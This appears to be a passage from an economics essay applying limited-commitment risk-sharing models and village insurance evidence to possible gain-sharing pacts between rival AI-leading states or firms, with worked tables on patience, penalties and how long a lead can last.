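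A sharing pact between AI rivals could work the same way. The leader would pay more while it was ahead if the followers agreed to pay something back once they had caught up. The followers' incomes would then be lower in those later periods than under a pact with no repayment. The arrangement also depends on the followers catching up.

### What patience does to the ranges

More patience brings the ranges closer together. In the village example, Ligon and colleagues find four cases.

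| Discount factor β | How the ranges fit together | What happens to the division |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.965 | All the ranges overlap | It eventually settles for good |
| 0.935 to 0.965 | The range for equal incomes overlaps the other two, which are separate | It changes only when the other household has a loss |
| 0.855 to 0.935 | No ranges overlap | It also changes when one household's loss ends |
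| Below 0.855 | Each range is a single point | Neither household ever pays |

When all the ranges overlap, any division inside the overlap gives full insurance. If the division starts outside the overlap, it moves to the edge as the parties' luck changes, then stays there.

The ranges also explain why the starting terms stop mattering for less patient parties. Once the division reaches an edge of its range, the earlier history no longer affects it. *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments* (Foss, Shneer and colleagues, 2014) proves that limited-commitment pacts settle into a single long-run pattern even when one period's luck depends on the last. The proof requires luck to keep returning to a state from which the process starts afresh.

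The lowest row of the table differs from the all-or-nothing contest, where even a very impatient winner paid something, because an unlucky household in the village still has half its usual income. A small gift is therefore worth only twice as much to that household as to the giver.

For two parties with even chances, a fixed total and no ties, the lowest patience at which they share anything is easy to work out. Let ρ be the value of a little extra income to the loser, divided by its value to the winner. Making a small gift costs the winner 1 unit of score today. In each later period, it has an even chance of making the same gift, at a cost of 1, or receiving it, at a gain of ρ. On average it gains (ρ − 1)/2 per period, and the weights on those periods add up to β/(1 − β). The winner pays if

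$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\rho-1}{2}\ge 1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \beta\ge\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

With square-root preferences, ρ is the square root of the winner's income divided by the loser's.

| Incomes without a pact | ρ | Patience needed to share anything | Patience needed for an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 1.22 | 0.899 | 0.950 |
| 80 and 20 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.838 |
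| 100 and 0 | Unlimited | Any above 0 | 0.586 |

At a discount factor of 0.6, rivals whose gains would split 80 to 20 without a pact share nothing, while rivals in an all-or-nothing contest share equally. A follower with a decent income of its own may therefore get no help from a leader that would have paid generously to save it from ruin.

### What a penalty adds

So far, a party that leaves has lost only the benefits of the pact. Ligon and colleagues also allow for a direct penalty, such as public disgrace or a reprimand from the village council. They show that a large enough penalty makes full insurance possible at any level of patience, and that the penalty need not be large if the parties are already close to achieving full insurance.

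In the all-or-nothing contest with β at 0.5, the winner stays if

$$1.5\sqrt{c}+0.5\sqrt{1-c}\ge 1.5-\text{penalty}$$

where the penalty is in units of score, and winning the whole prize once scores 1. With no penalty, the winner pays 36 per cent. A penalty of 0.05 raises this to about 45 per cent, and a penalty of 0.086 is enough for an equal split.

A penalty for breaking the pact can raise the pact's value by more than the penalty itself. In the 1997 village example, Ligon and colleagues set the penalty at 5 per cent of the total value of full insurance. Close to the level of patience at which sharing would otherwise stop, it raised the pact's value by up to 30 per cent of the value of full insurance. The penalty lets each household promise a slightly larger payment. Both households then have more to lose by leaving, which makes a still larger payment believable. With any penalty above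 zero, the households share something at every level of patience.

Penalties for leaving can also bind the weaker party. Without a penalty, no party accepts a score below what it would get by going it alone. A penalty may keep a party in a pact that has become worse than going it alone, as long as the difference is smaller than the penalty. A follower could then be stuck making repayments it would rather escape.

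The timing of the penalty also affects who wants to leave. Ligon and colleagues show that if the penalty is the same after every outcome, a party on the point of leaving is always one that has to pay. If the penalty is small now but will be large later, even a party that is receiving money may want to leave before it grows. An AI leader that expected sanctions to weaken would have the opposite incentive, to stay for now and leave later.

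## Do people and countries share risk as the models predict?

Most tests of these models use surveys of farming villages. If a village pooled its risks completely, each household's consumption would follow the village's total income, and the household's own good or bad year would make no further difference. The economist Robert Townsend tested this on Indian villages in 1994 and found that they came fairly close to full insurance, but that a household's own income still affected how much it consumed. Ligon and colleagues report that other economists have rejected full insurance in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Thailand, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines.

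Limited-commitment models predict partial insurance when the parties are not patient enough. But partial insurance could have other causes, such as neighbours hiding part of their income. To support the models, a test has to show that the temptation to leave explains how much households share, and when.

### Three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues ran such a test on Townsend's data, which an agricultural research institute had collected from 1975 to 1984 in three villages in southern India: Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara. The researchers used the six years with the most reliable figures and the 106 households present throughout. They measured consumption as spending on food and clothing, adjusted for household size.

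They treated each household as one party to a pact and the rest of its village as the other, then worked in four steps.

1. From the household's recorded incomes, they estimated how likely it was to have a low, middling or high income, and did the same for the rest of the village with five levels.
2. They took the household's consumption in the first year as the starting division.
3. They fed in each later year's actual incomes and used the rule for updating the division to predict consumption.
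4. They searched for the patience, risk aversion and penalty for leaving that brought the predictions closest to what households really consumed.

They compared the best pact with going it alone, with full insurance, and with Coate and Ravallion's memoryless pact, in which payments depend only on current incomes. This table gives the correlation between predicted and actual consumption, where 1 is a perfect match.

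| Village | Going it alone | Full insurance | Memoryless pact | Best pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 0.659 | 0.600 | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Shirapur | 0.491 | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.616 |
| Kanzara | 0.592 | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.756 |

In every village, both models that allow households to walk away from the pact predicted consumption better than full insurance did. In Aurepalle, even a household's own income predicted its consumption better than full insurance did. Adding memory to the pact improved the predictions much less than allowing for walking away, and in Aurepalle it made almost no difference. On this measure, the village data support the participation constraint more strongly than they support the finer rule about who repays whom.

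Allowing households to walk away also gave more believable estimates of their risk aversion. Economists measure risk aversion on a scale where square-root preferences score 0.5 and logarithmic preferences score 1. To fit the full-insurance model, households in Kanzara would need to score 0.01, which is almost indifferent to risk, and households in Aurepalle would need to score 26.6. With either pact, the estimates for all three villages fell between 1.4 and 1.6.

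The estimates of patience are less settled, because Ligon and colleagues fitted the best pact in two ways. One version matched how much each household consumed, while the other matched only how each household's share of the village's consumption changed from year to year.

| Village | β, fitted to consumption | Penalty, fitted to consumption | β, fitted to changes | Penalty, fitted to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
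| Aurepalle | 0.70 | 12% | 0.85 | About 0 |
| Shirapur | 0.71 | 16% | 0.95 | About 0 |
| Kanzara | 0.95 | 21% | 0.94 | About 0 |

The penalty is the permanent cut in consumption that would hurt a household as much as being punished for leaving. In Aurepalle and Shirapur, the version fitted to consumption describes fairly impatient people who keep their promises mostly because their neighbours would punish them for breaking them. In the version fitted to changes in consumption, people are patient and keep their promises only because they would otherwise lose future help. The second version is more useful for a sharing pact between states, because states have no village council to shame a defaulter.

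The version fitted to changes also matches the yearly ups and downs better. When a household's share of village income rose by 10 percentage points, its share of consumption rose by about 2.8 points in Aurepalle, 1.2 in Shirapur and 1.3 in Kanzara. The version fitted to consumption predicted almost no response. The version fitted to changes predicted about 1.3 points in every village, which matches Shirapur and Kanzara but is less than half the figure for Aurepalle.

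Ligon and colleagues then subtracted each model's predictions from actual consumption and checked whether income still explained the remainder. It did for the memoryless pact and for the best pact fitted to consumption levels. For the best pact fitted to changes in consumption, the remaining link with income was almost exactly zero across the three villages together. They conclude that limited commitment can explain the puzzle Townsend found.

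But the same version fails to explain who is rich. It predicts much more inequality than the villages had, and the error is largest for the wealthiest households, which consumed less than they could have insisted on under the model. Ligon and colleagues suggest explanations other than generosity, which would have been encouraging for a sharing pact. Richer people may be more averse to a given proportional risk, or their households may be larger and need less per head. The rich may also save more, and the model leaves out savings. In these villages, total recorded income was between 1.2 and 2.9 times total consumption, and Ligon and colleagues had to scale incomes down to make the two match. They expect that ignoring savings makes households look more patient, more risk-averse or more afraid of punishment than they are.

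An independent measure of patience supports this. J. L. Pender, an economist who ran experiments in the same group of villages, found discount factors of only 0.4 to 0.6. If those figures are right, fear of losing future help cannot fully explain the sharing, and something else must have kept households sharing.

### Family feeling and written contracts

Affection might be part of that something else. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, in work that Ligon and colleagues summarise, extended the model to people who care about each other and tested it on data from India and Pakistan. Under the best pact, gifts are partly loans, so of two households with the same income this year, the one that has received more help in the past should get less now. Foster and Rosenzweig found this pattern, and concluded that the temptation to leave substantially limits how much villagers share, but that altruism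 weakens that temptation.

*Temporary Migration and Endogenous Risk-Sharing in Village India* (Morten, 2017) repeated the test on a later survey of Indian villages, from 2001 to 2004, and found the same pattern. Susan Lund and Marcel Fafchamps also found behaviour consistent with limited commitment among rice farmers in the Philippines. The evidence on altruism is more divided. The Philippine farmers insured each other within networks of friends and relatives, but Lund and Fafchamps found little sign that altruism motivated the payments. Networks of relatives may matter because people in them meet often and know each other's business. Rival governments would meet less often, know less about each other, and have little affection to make up for it.

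Villagers also use ordinary contracts. Dubois, Jullien and Magnac (2008), in *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs*, model households that can sign enforceable contracts for some events and rely on informal promises for the rest. Their estimates for Pakistani villages suggest that households are sometimes close to leaving the informal arrangement, and that they use formal contracts to make this less common. Two AI firms could similarly write a contract for the parts a court can easily judge and leave the rest to mutual interest. Two states would need another way to make part of their deal enforceable.

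### What happens when the fallback improves

If members keep a pact because they fear going it alone, anything that makes going it alone less painful should weaken the pact. Krueger and Perri (2010), in *Public versus Private Risk Sharing*, study an extreme case, in which a government's attempt to insure people leaves them less insured than before. The government taxes the lucky and pays the unlucky, and nobody can escape the tax. A household that breaks its private promises still receives the public payments, so it has less to fear from breaking them.

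The two-party contest from earlier sections, with square-root preferences and a discount factor of 0.8, shows the effect. Suppose the winner would keep the whole prize without a tax, but a government transfers part of it to the loser before any private payment. The two parties then make the best private pact they can sustain after the tax.

| Incomes after tax (winner, loser) | Private payment to the loser | Final division (winner, loser) |
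|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 50 | 50, 50 |
| 90, 10 | 40 | 50, 50 |
| 80, 20 | 23 | 57, 43 |
| 70, 30 | 2 | 68, 32 |
| 60, 40 | 0 | 60, 40 |

A tax of 10 takes a tenth of the prize, which the winner would have paid the loser anyway. A tax of 30 leaves the loser with 32 instead of 50, because private payments have almost stopped. Once they have stopped completely, higher taxes help the loser again, but only a tax of 50 would restore the equal split.

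With many households, the result depends on how patient they are. Krueger and Perri estimated the risk in American earnings from a household survey covering 2000 to 2007, and calculated what would happen if taxes removed between 0 and 40 per cent of it.

| Discount factor β | Effect of more public insurance on total insurance |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Falls, because private insurance shrinks by more than public insurance grows |
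| 0.90 | Stays about the same |
| 0.80 | Rises, because private insurance shrinks by less |

Patient households already insure each other well, so they have more to lose when the threat of exclusion weakens. Krueger and Perri calculated these results from a model. They didn't observe households responding to a change in taxes, and they left out other effects of taxation, such as weaker incentives to work. The result also depends on why private insurance is incomplete. When they replaced the temptation to leave with a simpler obstacle, in which people can only save, or borrow up to a limit, public insurance never reduced total insurance.

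People can create their own fallback by migrating for work. In the Indian villages that Morten studied, a fifth of households sent someone to work in a city in any given year, usually for about six months. Families did this more often when the monsoon was poor. Villages with more migration shared risk less well, though that alone doesn't show which caused the other.

Morten fitted a limited-commitment model to the data, with an estimated discount factor of 0.75, and used it to simulate the same villages if nobody could migrate. The correlation between a household's income and its consumption was 6 per cent without migration and 20 per cent with it. Households that stayed at home lost almost as much insurance as the others, because the people who would have helped them could now migrate.

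The loss was large enough to cancel the benefit of migrating. The chance to migrate was worth as much as a 22 per cent rise in consumption to households with no insurance, and a 16 per cent rise to those that could only save and borrow. For households in a limited-commitment pact, it was equivalent to a 16.5 per cent fall in consumption. Much of that loss came from the hardship of living away from home, but Morten still found a loss of 8.7 per cent after setting the hardship to zero. A public employment scheme that provided work in the village had a similar side effect in the model. Households migrated less and shared less, which removed between 50 and 90 per cent of the scheme's benefit.

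Those magnitudes vary between versions of the paper. In Morten's 2016 draft, the chance to migrate was worth 18.9 points less under a limited-commitment pact than when insurance did not respond, compared with 32 points less in the 2017 version. The employment scheme lost 55 to 70 per cent of its benefit in the 2016 draft. The direction of the effects did not change, and Morten also reports in the published 2019 version that the scheme reduced risk sharing.

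Meghir, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Migration and Informal Insurance*, using a randomised experiment in Bangladesh. The experiment covered 100 poor villages in a northern region where food runs short before the main harvest. In each of 68 randomly chosen villages, 19 poor households were offered $8.50 each, about the price of a return bus ticket, if one member went away to work. The offer raised migration by 22 percentage points that year and by 11 points the next year, when no payment was offered.

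Sharing improved in those villages. Two and a half years after the offer, the link between a household's income and its consumption was 40 per cent weaker than in the other villages. Households made larger transfers to each other and were more likely to say that friends and family in the village helped them. Meghir and colleagues found that neither higher saving nor survey errors explained the difference. They estimate that the programme was worth as much as a permanent 12.9 per cent rise in consumption, three times what it would have been worth without the better sharing.

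Morten also co-wrote the Bangladesh study, which uses an extended version of the Indian model to explain both results. A migrant gives up some income at home for a chance of a job in the city, and may come back with nothing. If that risk is large, few people will take it without neighbours who will feed them if it goes wrong. Paying for the bus ticket then brings more money into the village, and migrants still need their neighbours. If migration is fairly safe, the migrant no longer needs the village, and cheaper travel weakens the pact.

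The effect of a subsidy also depends on how long it lasts. When Meghir and colleagues simulated a permanent subsidy in the same Bangladeshi villages, risk sharing got worse, although households were still better off overall. A subsidy that arrives every year gives a household a better fallback if it leaves the pact, while a single payment hardly changes that fallback. The experiment tested only the temporary subsidy, so the claim about a permanent one depends on the model.

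An AI rival still deciding how much to stake on an uncertain technology is like a poor Bangladeshi family considering a trip to the city. A promise of help if the bet fails might make the rival more willing to join a pact. A leader that already has a lasting advantage is more like a family with a permanent subsidy. Morten's results and the calculation by Meghir and colleagues both suggest that such a leader would share less.

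### From harvests to nations

Countries resemble the parties to an AI pact more than villages do, but risk sharing among them is harder to test because there are few of them and their economies are linked by trade and lending. If countries insured each other fully, their consumption would move together more closely than their output, since each country's consumption would be protected from its own recessions. In practice, their consumption moves together less closely than their output.

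To study this puzzle, Perri and the economist Patrick Kehoe built a model of two countries that produce goods and accumulate capital. Either country can refuse to repay its foreign debts, but it then loses the chance to borrow again. Adding this option to default to a standard model of international business cycles brings the model's predictions closer to the data. This supports the idea that limited commitment restricts insurance between nations. It is weaker evidence than the village studies, because countries might also share little risk for reasons unrelated to broken promises, such as the cost of moving goods or the fact that few governments have tried to arrange such insurance.

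Another model suggests that how well a country is insured may depend on how rich it is. Reichlin's *Relating Output and Volatility in a Model of International Risk Sharing* studies countries that invest as well as consume and cannot commit to repaying what they owe. A country's consumption can be fairly stable when it is poor, volatile as it develops, and stable again once it is rich. Reichlin also finds that financial markets with sensible borrowing limits may not reach the best self-enforcing outcome without a supranational authority that forces some redistribution within poor countries. Countries that need such an authority to share ordinary risks would have even more use for one after an AI race.

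All of this evidence comes from modest risks that keep recurring, and the recurrence matters. With square-root preferences and a yearly discount factor of 0.85 (the estimate for Aurepalle when fitted to changes), a party would clear the 0.586 threshold for splitting an all-or-nothing prize equally only if the prize were drawn again at least every three years. A farmer waits one year for the next harvest, but nobody knows how long a follower in AI would have to wait for another chance to lead.

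The AI case also differs in how much one party could gain. Ligon and colleagues had to estimate each household's prospects from six years of income, and they warn that rare disasters missing from those years would make going it alone look more attractive than it was. With AI, the missing event is a rare windfall, which has the opposite effect. No household in the sample gained most of the village's income for good, and by Laczó's formula, even a small chance of such an outcome can break an agreement that would otherwise hold.

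The villages therefore provide better evidence on the direction of these effects than on their size. People without courts insure each other, but not fully, and they probably share less when their fallback improves permanently. The percentages come from neighbours who face similar risks every year and who may be related or afraid of being shamed. An AI leader would have fewer of those reasons to share, and its followers could not count on a later setback to make it need their help.

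## What happens when the lead may never reverse?

A lucky party shares its gains under a pact because it expects its luck to turn. Ligon and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that any outcome has some chance of following any other from one period to the next. They note that it would be enough if every outcome could eventually lead to every other. A permanent lead violates even this weaker condition, because the other party can never lead again.

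A permanent leader would therefore pay nothing, since it would never need the followers' help and ending the pact would save it money.

How long the leader expects to stay ahead matters for a sharing pact, as does whether the lead ever ends. Foss and colleagues prove that pacts settle into a single long-run pattern, but their proof requires luck to return to its starting point within a finite time on average. A lead with an infinite average length would fail that condition, even if it were certain to end some day.

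### How long a lead can last before equal sharing fails

The all-or-nothing contest with square-root preferences can model a lasting lead with one change, which is that this year's leader stays ahead next year with probability *p* rather than being drawn afresh. A lead then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) years on average. The discount factor β is 0.95 a year. A leader who leaves loses only the pact itself, so the go-alone fraction is 1 and there is no penalty. The results are an original illustration, not a published estimate.

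The chance that today's leader is ahead *t* years from now is $\tfrac12\left(1+(2p-1)^t\right)$. Multiplying each year's chance by $\beta^t$ and summing over all years gives the weight the leader puts on leading. The remaining weight is on following.

$$\text{leading}=\frac{A+B}{2},\qquad \text{following}=\frac{A-B}{2},\qquad A=\frac{1}{1-\beta},\qquad B=\frac{1}{1-\beta(2p-1)}$$

*A* is the total weight of all the years, which is 20 when β is 0.95. If a lead lasts 50 years on average, *p* is 0.98 and *B* is about 11.4. The leader then puts a weight of 15.7 on leading and 4.3 on following.

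Suppose the leader of the day keeps a share *c* of the total. Staying in the pact is worth $\sqrt{c}$ in each leading year and $\sqrt{1-c}$ in each following year. Going it alone is worth 1 in each leading year and nothing in the others. Dividing both sides by the weight on leading gives the condition for staying:

$$\sqrt{c}+k\sqrt{1-c}\;\ge\;1,\qquad k=\frac{A-B}{A+B}$$

The number *k* compares the years the leader expects to follow with the years it expects to lead. With an equal split, the condition becomes $k\ge\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.414. If *k* is smaller, the leader keeps

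$$c=\left(\frac{1-k^2}{1+k^2}\right)^2$$

and pays the follower the rest. Setting *p* to one half brings back the earlier results for a fresh draw each period, including the 0.586 threshold.

| Average length of a lead | *p* | *k* | Follower's part | Benefit beforehand, as a percentage of full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 years | 0.963 | 0.41 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 years | 0.98 | 0.28 | 26% | 90% |
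| 100 years | 0.99 | 0.16 | 10% | 63% |
| 200 years | 0.995 | 0.09 | 3% | 38% |
| Permanent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An equal split holds if leads last up to about 27 years on average. Beyond that, the payment falls quickly, and doubling the average lead from 100 to 200 years cuts it by more than two thirds. The last column gives the pact's value to both parties before they know who will lead. This value falls more slowly than the payment, as it does with impatient winners.

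These lengths depend heavily on patience. Under the same assumptions, the longest average lead that supports an equal split is $\sqrt2\,\beta/(1-\beta)$ years. That is about 8 years for a discount factor of 0.85, one of the estimates for Aurepalle, 13 years at 0.90 and 140 years at 0.99. A government focused on the next election might stop sharing equally if it expected to lead for a decade, while a very patient one would keep sharing equally even if it expected to lead for several generations.

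### How bad losing has to be

If preferences are logarithmic and the loser gets nothing, the length of the lead doesn't matter as long as the leader has some chance of ever falling behind. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so refusing to share is an infinitely bad prospect. To avoid it, the leader would accept an equal split, or a hundredth of the total, even if its chance of losing the lead were one in a billion each year. We shouldn't expect a government to behave this way, because the result mostly reflects how the logarithm behaves at zero.

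It does show that the answer depends on how badly off the loser would be. The general condition for an equal split is that *k* is at least the winner's loss from sharing equally divided by the loser's gain from it, both measured in units of score. The leader pays anything at all only if *k* times ρ is at least 1, where ρ is again the value of a little extra income to the loser divided by its value to the winner. This is because a small gift lowers the leader's score by 1 in each year it leads and raises it by ρ in each year it follows. With β at 0.95, payments stop once leads average more than 19 × (ρ − 1) years.

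The next table gives the longest average lead, in years, that each kind of sharing can survive.

| Incomes without a pact | Equal split, square root | Any payment, square root | Equal split, logarithm | Any payment, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 27 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 99 and 1 | 21 | 170 | 90 | 1,862 |
| 90 and 10 | 12 | 38 | 33 | 152 |
| 80 and 20 | 7 | 19 | 18 | 57 |

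"No limit" means that the pact holds however long leads last on average, as long as they might end. If the loser would have a tenth of the total on its own, a leader with square-root utility shares nothing once leads average more than 38 years. In Forethought's example, where the winner has 10,000 units and the loser has 1, parties with logarithmic utility could sustain an equal split even when leads average more than 200 years.

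In *Asset Pricing when Risk Sharing is Limited by Default* (1998), Alvarez and Jermann prove a general version of the result that payments stop. To explain the prices of assets such as shares and bonds, they model people with uncertain incomes who trade promises to pay in the next period and can default on them. Defaulters lose all their assets and must live on their own income from then on, but nobody can take that income away. Each person can therefore borrow only as much as they would later choose to repay. Their later paper, *Efficiency, Equilibrium, and Asset Pricing with Risk of Default* (2000), describes how these limits prevent default but leave people less well insured.

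Alvarez and Jermann find four conditions, any one of which leaves going it alone as the only possible outcome:

- the parties are impatient enough
- they are close enough to indifferent to risk
- their individual luck varies little enough
- their luck is persistent enough

The model of persistence mixes an ordinary process of changing luck with one in which nothing ever changes. All sharing stops once the weight on the unchanging process gets close enough to 1. The proof assumes that every party always has some income. That is why every row of the table with a positive income for the loser has a limit beyond which sharing stops. In the first row, where the loser has no income, the square-root leader keeps paying something, though less and less, until the lead is permanent.

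They also show that a party whose income always moves in line with everyone's total income has no reason to join any insurance arrangement, and would default on any debt it took on. The other parties cannot protect it from risks they all share. A permanent AI leader with a steady nine tenths of the world's gains would be in this position. It might still suffer a global recession or a war, but its followers would suffer too and would be unable to help.

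### What fast growth does

The analysis so far assumes a fixed total, but the gains from AI would probably grow. Laczó showed that, for a standard family of preferences, making everyone richer by the same factor, once and for all, leaves the threshold unchanged. Steady growth differs because the total keeps rising. Alvarez and Jermann show that, for the same preferences, a growing economy behaves like one with a fixed total and a different discount factor. Whether growth makes the parties act more or less patiently depends on how risk-averse they are.

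With square-root preferences, growth of 5 per cent a year raises the effective discount factor from 0.95 to about 0.973, because the leader cares more about later years when there will be more to share. An equal split in the all-or-nothing contest then survives leads that average 52 years instead of 27. At about 11 per cent growth the effective discount factor reaches 1, so the distant future counts as much as the present and the formula no longer works.

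With logarithmic preferences, growth makes no difference. With preferences twice as risk-averse as the logarithm, growth weakens the pact. If the loser would otherwise have a tenth of the total, such parties could share equally through leads averaging up to 152 years without growth, but only 76 years with growth of 5 per cent. They expect to be rich later whether they lead or follow, so they value later insurance less. A very fast AI boom could therefore strengthen or weaken a sharing pact, depending on how risk-averse the governments are.

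### When the winner controls everything

Political scientists and economists have studied a closely related problem in which the prize is power itself. *A Theory of Political Compromise*, by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, models two governing parties, and the updating rule also covers this model. The party in power could take the whole pie, but it compromises because it may be in opposition later. Each party's political strength varies, and its strength in the next period depends on its strength now.

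The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), reports that the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it has been stronger at any time since it last took power. This follows from the updating rule. Suppose a leader at its strongest will stay in the pact only if it gets 80 per cent, and later weakens enough that it would stay for 70. The best pact still gives it 80, because the leader still accepts that division and changing it would add needless risk. Its share falls only when the other side takes over. In an AI pact, the leader's strongest moment would set the terms for the rest of its lead, so a follower that merely narrowed the gap would get no better deal.

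Dixit and colleagues also find that constitutional supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain whoever is in power, can reduce compromise. One reason may be that such a rule, like the taxes in the previous section, gives the ruling party less to fear if compromise breaks down.

### Would a secure leader be more generous?

There is a respectable argument that a long lead should help followers. The economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson argued that a dictator who expects to rule for a long time should govern better than a roving bandit who robs a place and moves on, because the dictator will be around to enjoy the results. Similarly, an AI leader with a secure position might take a long view and treat its followers well.

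Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, reach the opposite conclusion in a model where several groups work and produce, and the group in power then decides who consumes what. The more likely the ruling group is to keep power, the more patient everyone must be to sustain an efficient arrangement in which each group's work and consumption stay the same whoever rules. The same is true in the square-root contest, where an equal split requires a discount factor of 0.64 when the leader has a 60 per cent chance of staying ahead each period, and 0.88 when it has a 90 per cent chance.

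The disagreement depends on when a ruler can be rewarded for good behaviour. If the reward comes only while the ruler is in power, a short stay gives it little to look forward to, and McGuire and Olson are right. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a social group goes on working and consuming after it loses power, so the others can still reward it then. Under full insurance, the group's reward is the same every year, so its chance of staying in power affects only what it could get by breaking the deal. An AI leader that became a follower would still exist as a state or a firm and could still receive payments, so the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues applies to it. McGuire and Olson's argument fits better where losing the lead would destroy the leader or remove its government, since no later payment could then reach those who had kept the promise.

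A long spell in power does reduce one kind of waste, according to Acemoglu and colleagues in the 2009 version of the paper. When no efficient arrangement is possible, the best pact makes the groups out of power produce less than would be efficient, so that the rulers have less to seize. A small cut in output does very little harm at first, and it immediately reduces the temptation to seize. This waste shrinks the longer one group stays in power. But that decline depends on the group happening to keep power, and the result that more secure power supports fewer efficient arrangements still holds.

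Their numerical examples compare a 60 per cent chance of keeping power with a 90 per cent chance. Before anyone knows who will rule, both parties prefer 60 per cent. Once they know, they may disagree. A ruler whose existing terms are poor prefers 90 per cent, because more secure power lets it insist on a better deal. A ruler that already has good terms can lose from the higher figure, because its rival will be just as secure once in power and will demand more.

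Acemoglu and colleagues treat the chance of keeping power as fixed and leave the question of how groups might change it to later work. A leader in AI could try to raise its chance, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. In the square-root contest, a leader that extended its expected lead from 50 years to 100 would raise its share from 74 to 90 per cent without breaking the pact. Rivals who want a durable pact would have to agree on limits to such moves, as well as on payments, before they know which of them will lead.

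### When nobody knows whether the lead is permanent

Real leaders would not know *p*, but would learn about it over time. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its lead is ordinary, ending after ten years on average, and a 10 per cent chance that it is permanent. With square-root preferences, β at 0.95 and nothing for the loser, an equal split is worth 14.1 to the leader in either case. Going it alone is worth 12.1 if the lead is ordinary and 20 if it is permanent. The leader therefore keeps sharing as long as it puts the chance of permanence below about 26 per cent.

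Each year without a reversal makes it more likely that the lead is permanent. After ten years in front, the leader would put the chance at 24 per cent, and after eleven at just over 26. By then it would no longer honour an equal split that it had accepted at the start, even though the only change was that it had stayed ahead for longer. The best pact could keep the leader in by giving it just enough extra each year. Payments to the follower would then shrink as its chance of catching up fell.

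## How well could an AI leader do alone?

A leader that expects to stay ahead permanently gains nothing from insurance, so it keeps sharing its gains only if leaving the pact would hurt it in some other way. The calculations so far assumed that a leader that left would lose only the pact itself. In practice, the followers could stop trading with a leader that broke its promise. That would lower its go-alone fraction φ, and the leader would suffer this loss even if it never fell behind.

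Both φ and the length of the lead depend on how the leader's economy grows. A leader that came to produce nearly everything would have little to buy from others.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative, describes how an AI leader might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

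Output has recently doubled about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. AI that could do all human work, physical as well as mental, might end this pattern. A country could then use its output to build more robots and computers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more robots and computers. Growth would speed up as the economy expanded. A simple formula for this is

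$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-gY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start and *g* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *g* times output, so the larger country always grows faster.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40 and neither trade with nor copy each other. If *g* is 0.001, the first initially grows at 6 per cent a year and the second at 4 per cent.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
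|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Most of the change comes at the end. The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so growth would have to slow before then. Forethought thinks a country could produce almost all of world output only if economies eventually doubled every couple of years or faster. It also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

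Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to cut off the others and still pull ahead.

Forethought considers it plausible that a leader in AI could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If United States output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States about 70 per cent of the total. China might also pass half if advanced AI needed a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, but if a bloc outgrew everyone else, its members might fear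 that some of them would later outgrow the rest.

### How fast the followers could copy

Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to invent each new technology, while the followers only have to imitate it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed.

Followers can copy some of a leader's advances without spying. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing time, included a graph of that relationship, and Forethought thinks this made similar models much easier to build. A rival can also buy access to a model and train its own on the answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

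A government could block such sales, but its own firms would lose money. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete hard for foreign customers, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI might, for example, teach German workers to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. The German firms might keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed for their business, but a single company could charge a monopoly price.

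A leader therefore has to choose between income and a lasting lead, because selling its AI abroad earns money but helps the followers catch up. In the terms of a sharing pact, restricting sales after leaving raises persistence *p* and lowers φ.

Forethought concludes that one country could outgrow the world only if it were well coordinated, willing to lose income, and determined to stop technology from spreading. It thinks this might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

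In online replies to the essay, one reader argued that a modest head start would be enough. Human engineers would still take about as long as ever to copy a product, so if the leader were inventing things a hundred times faster than before, the product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Spying would also become harder once AI replaced the people who knew the secrets. At a hundred times the normal speed, the leader would make 50 years of progress in six months, so even a small country might outgrow the rest if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

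Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. The two agreed that much depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson estimated that being six months behind during very fast software progress might be like having a thousandth as many researchers, each thinking a quarter as fast. He accepted that Germany might then copy too slowly to keep up. But software progress would eventually slow, and the followers' AI would catch up. The leader would need to own more than half of the world's useful machinery by then.

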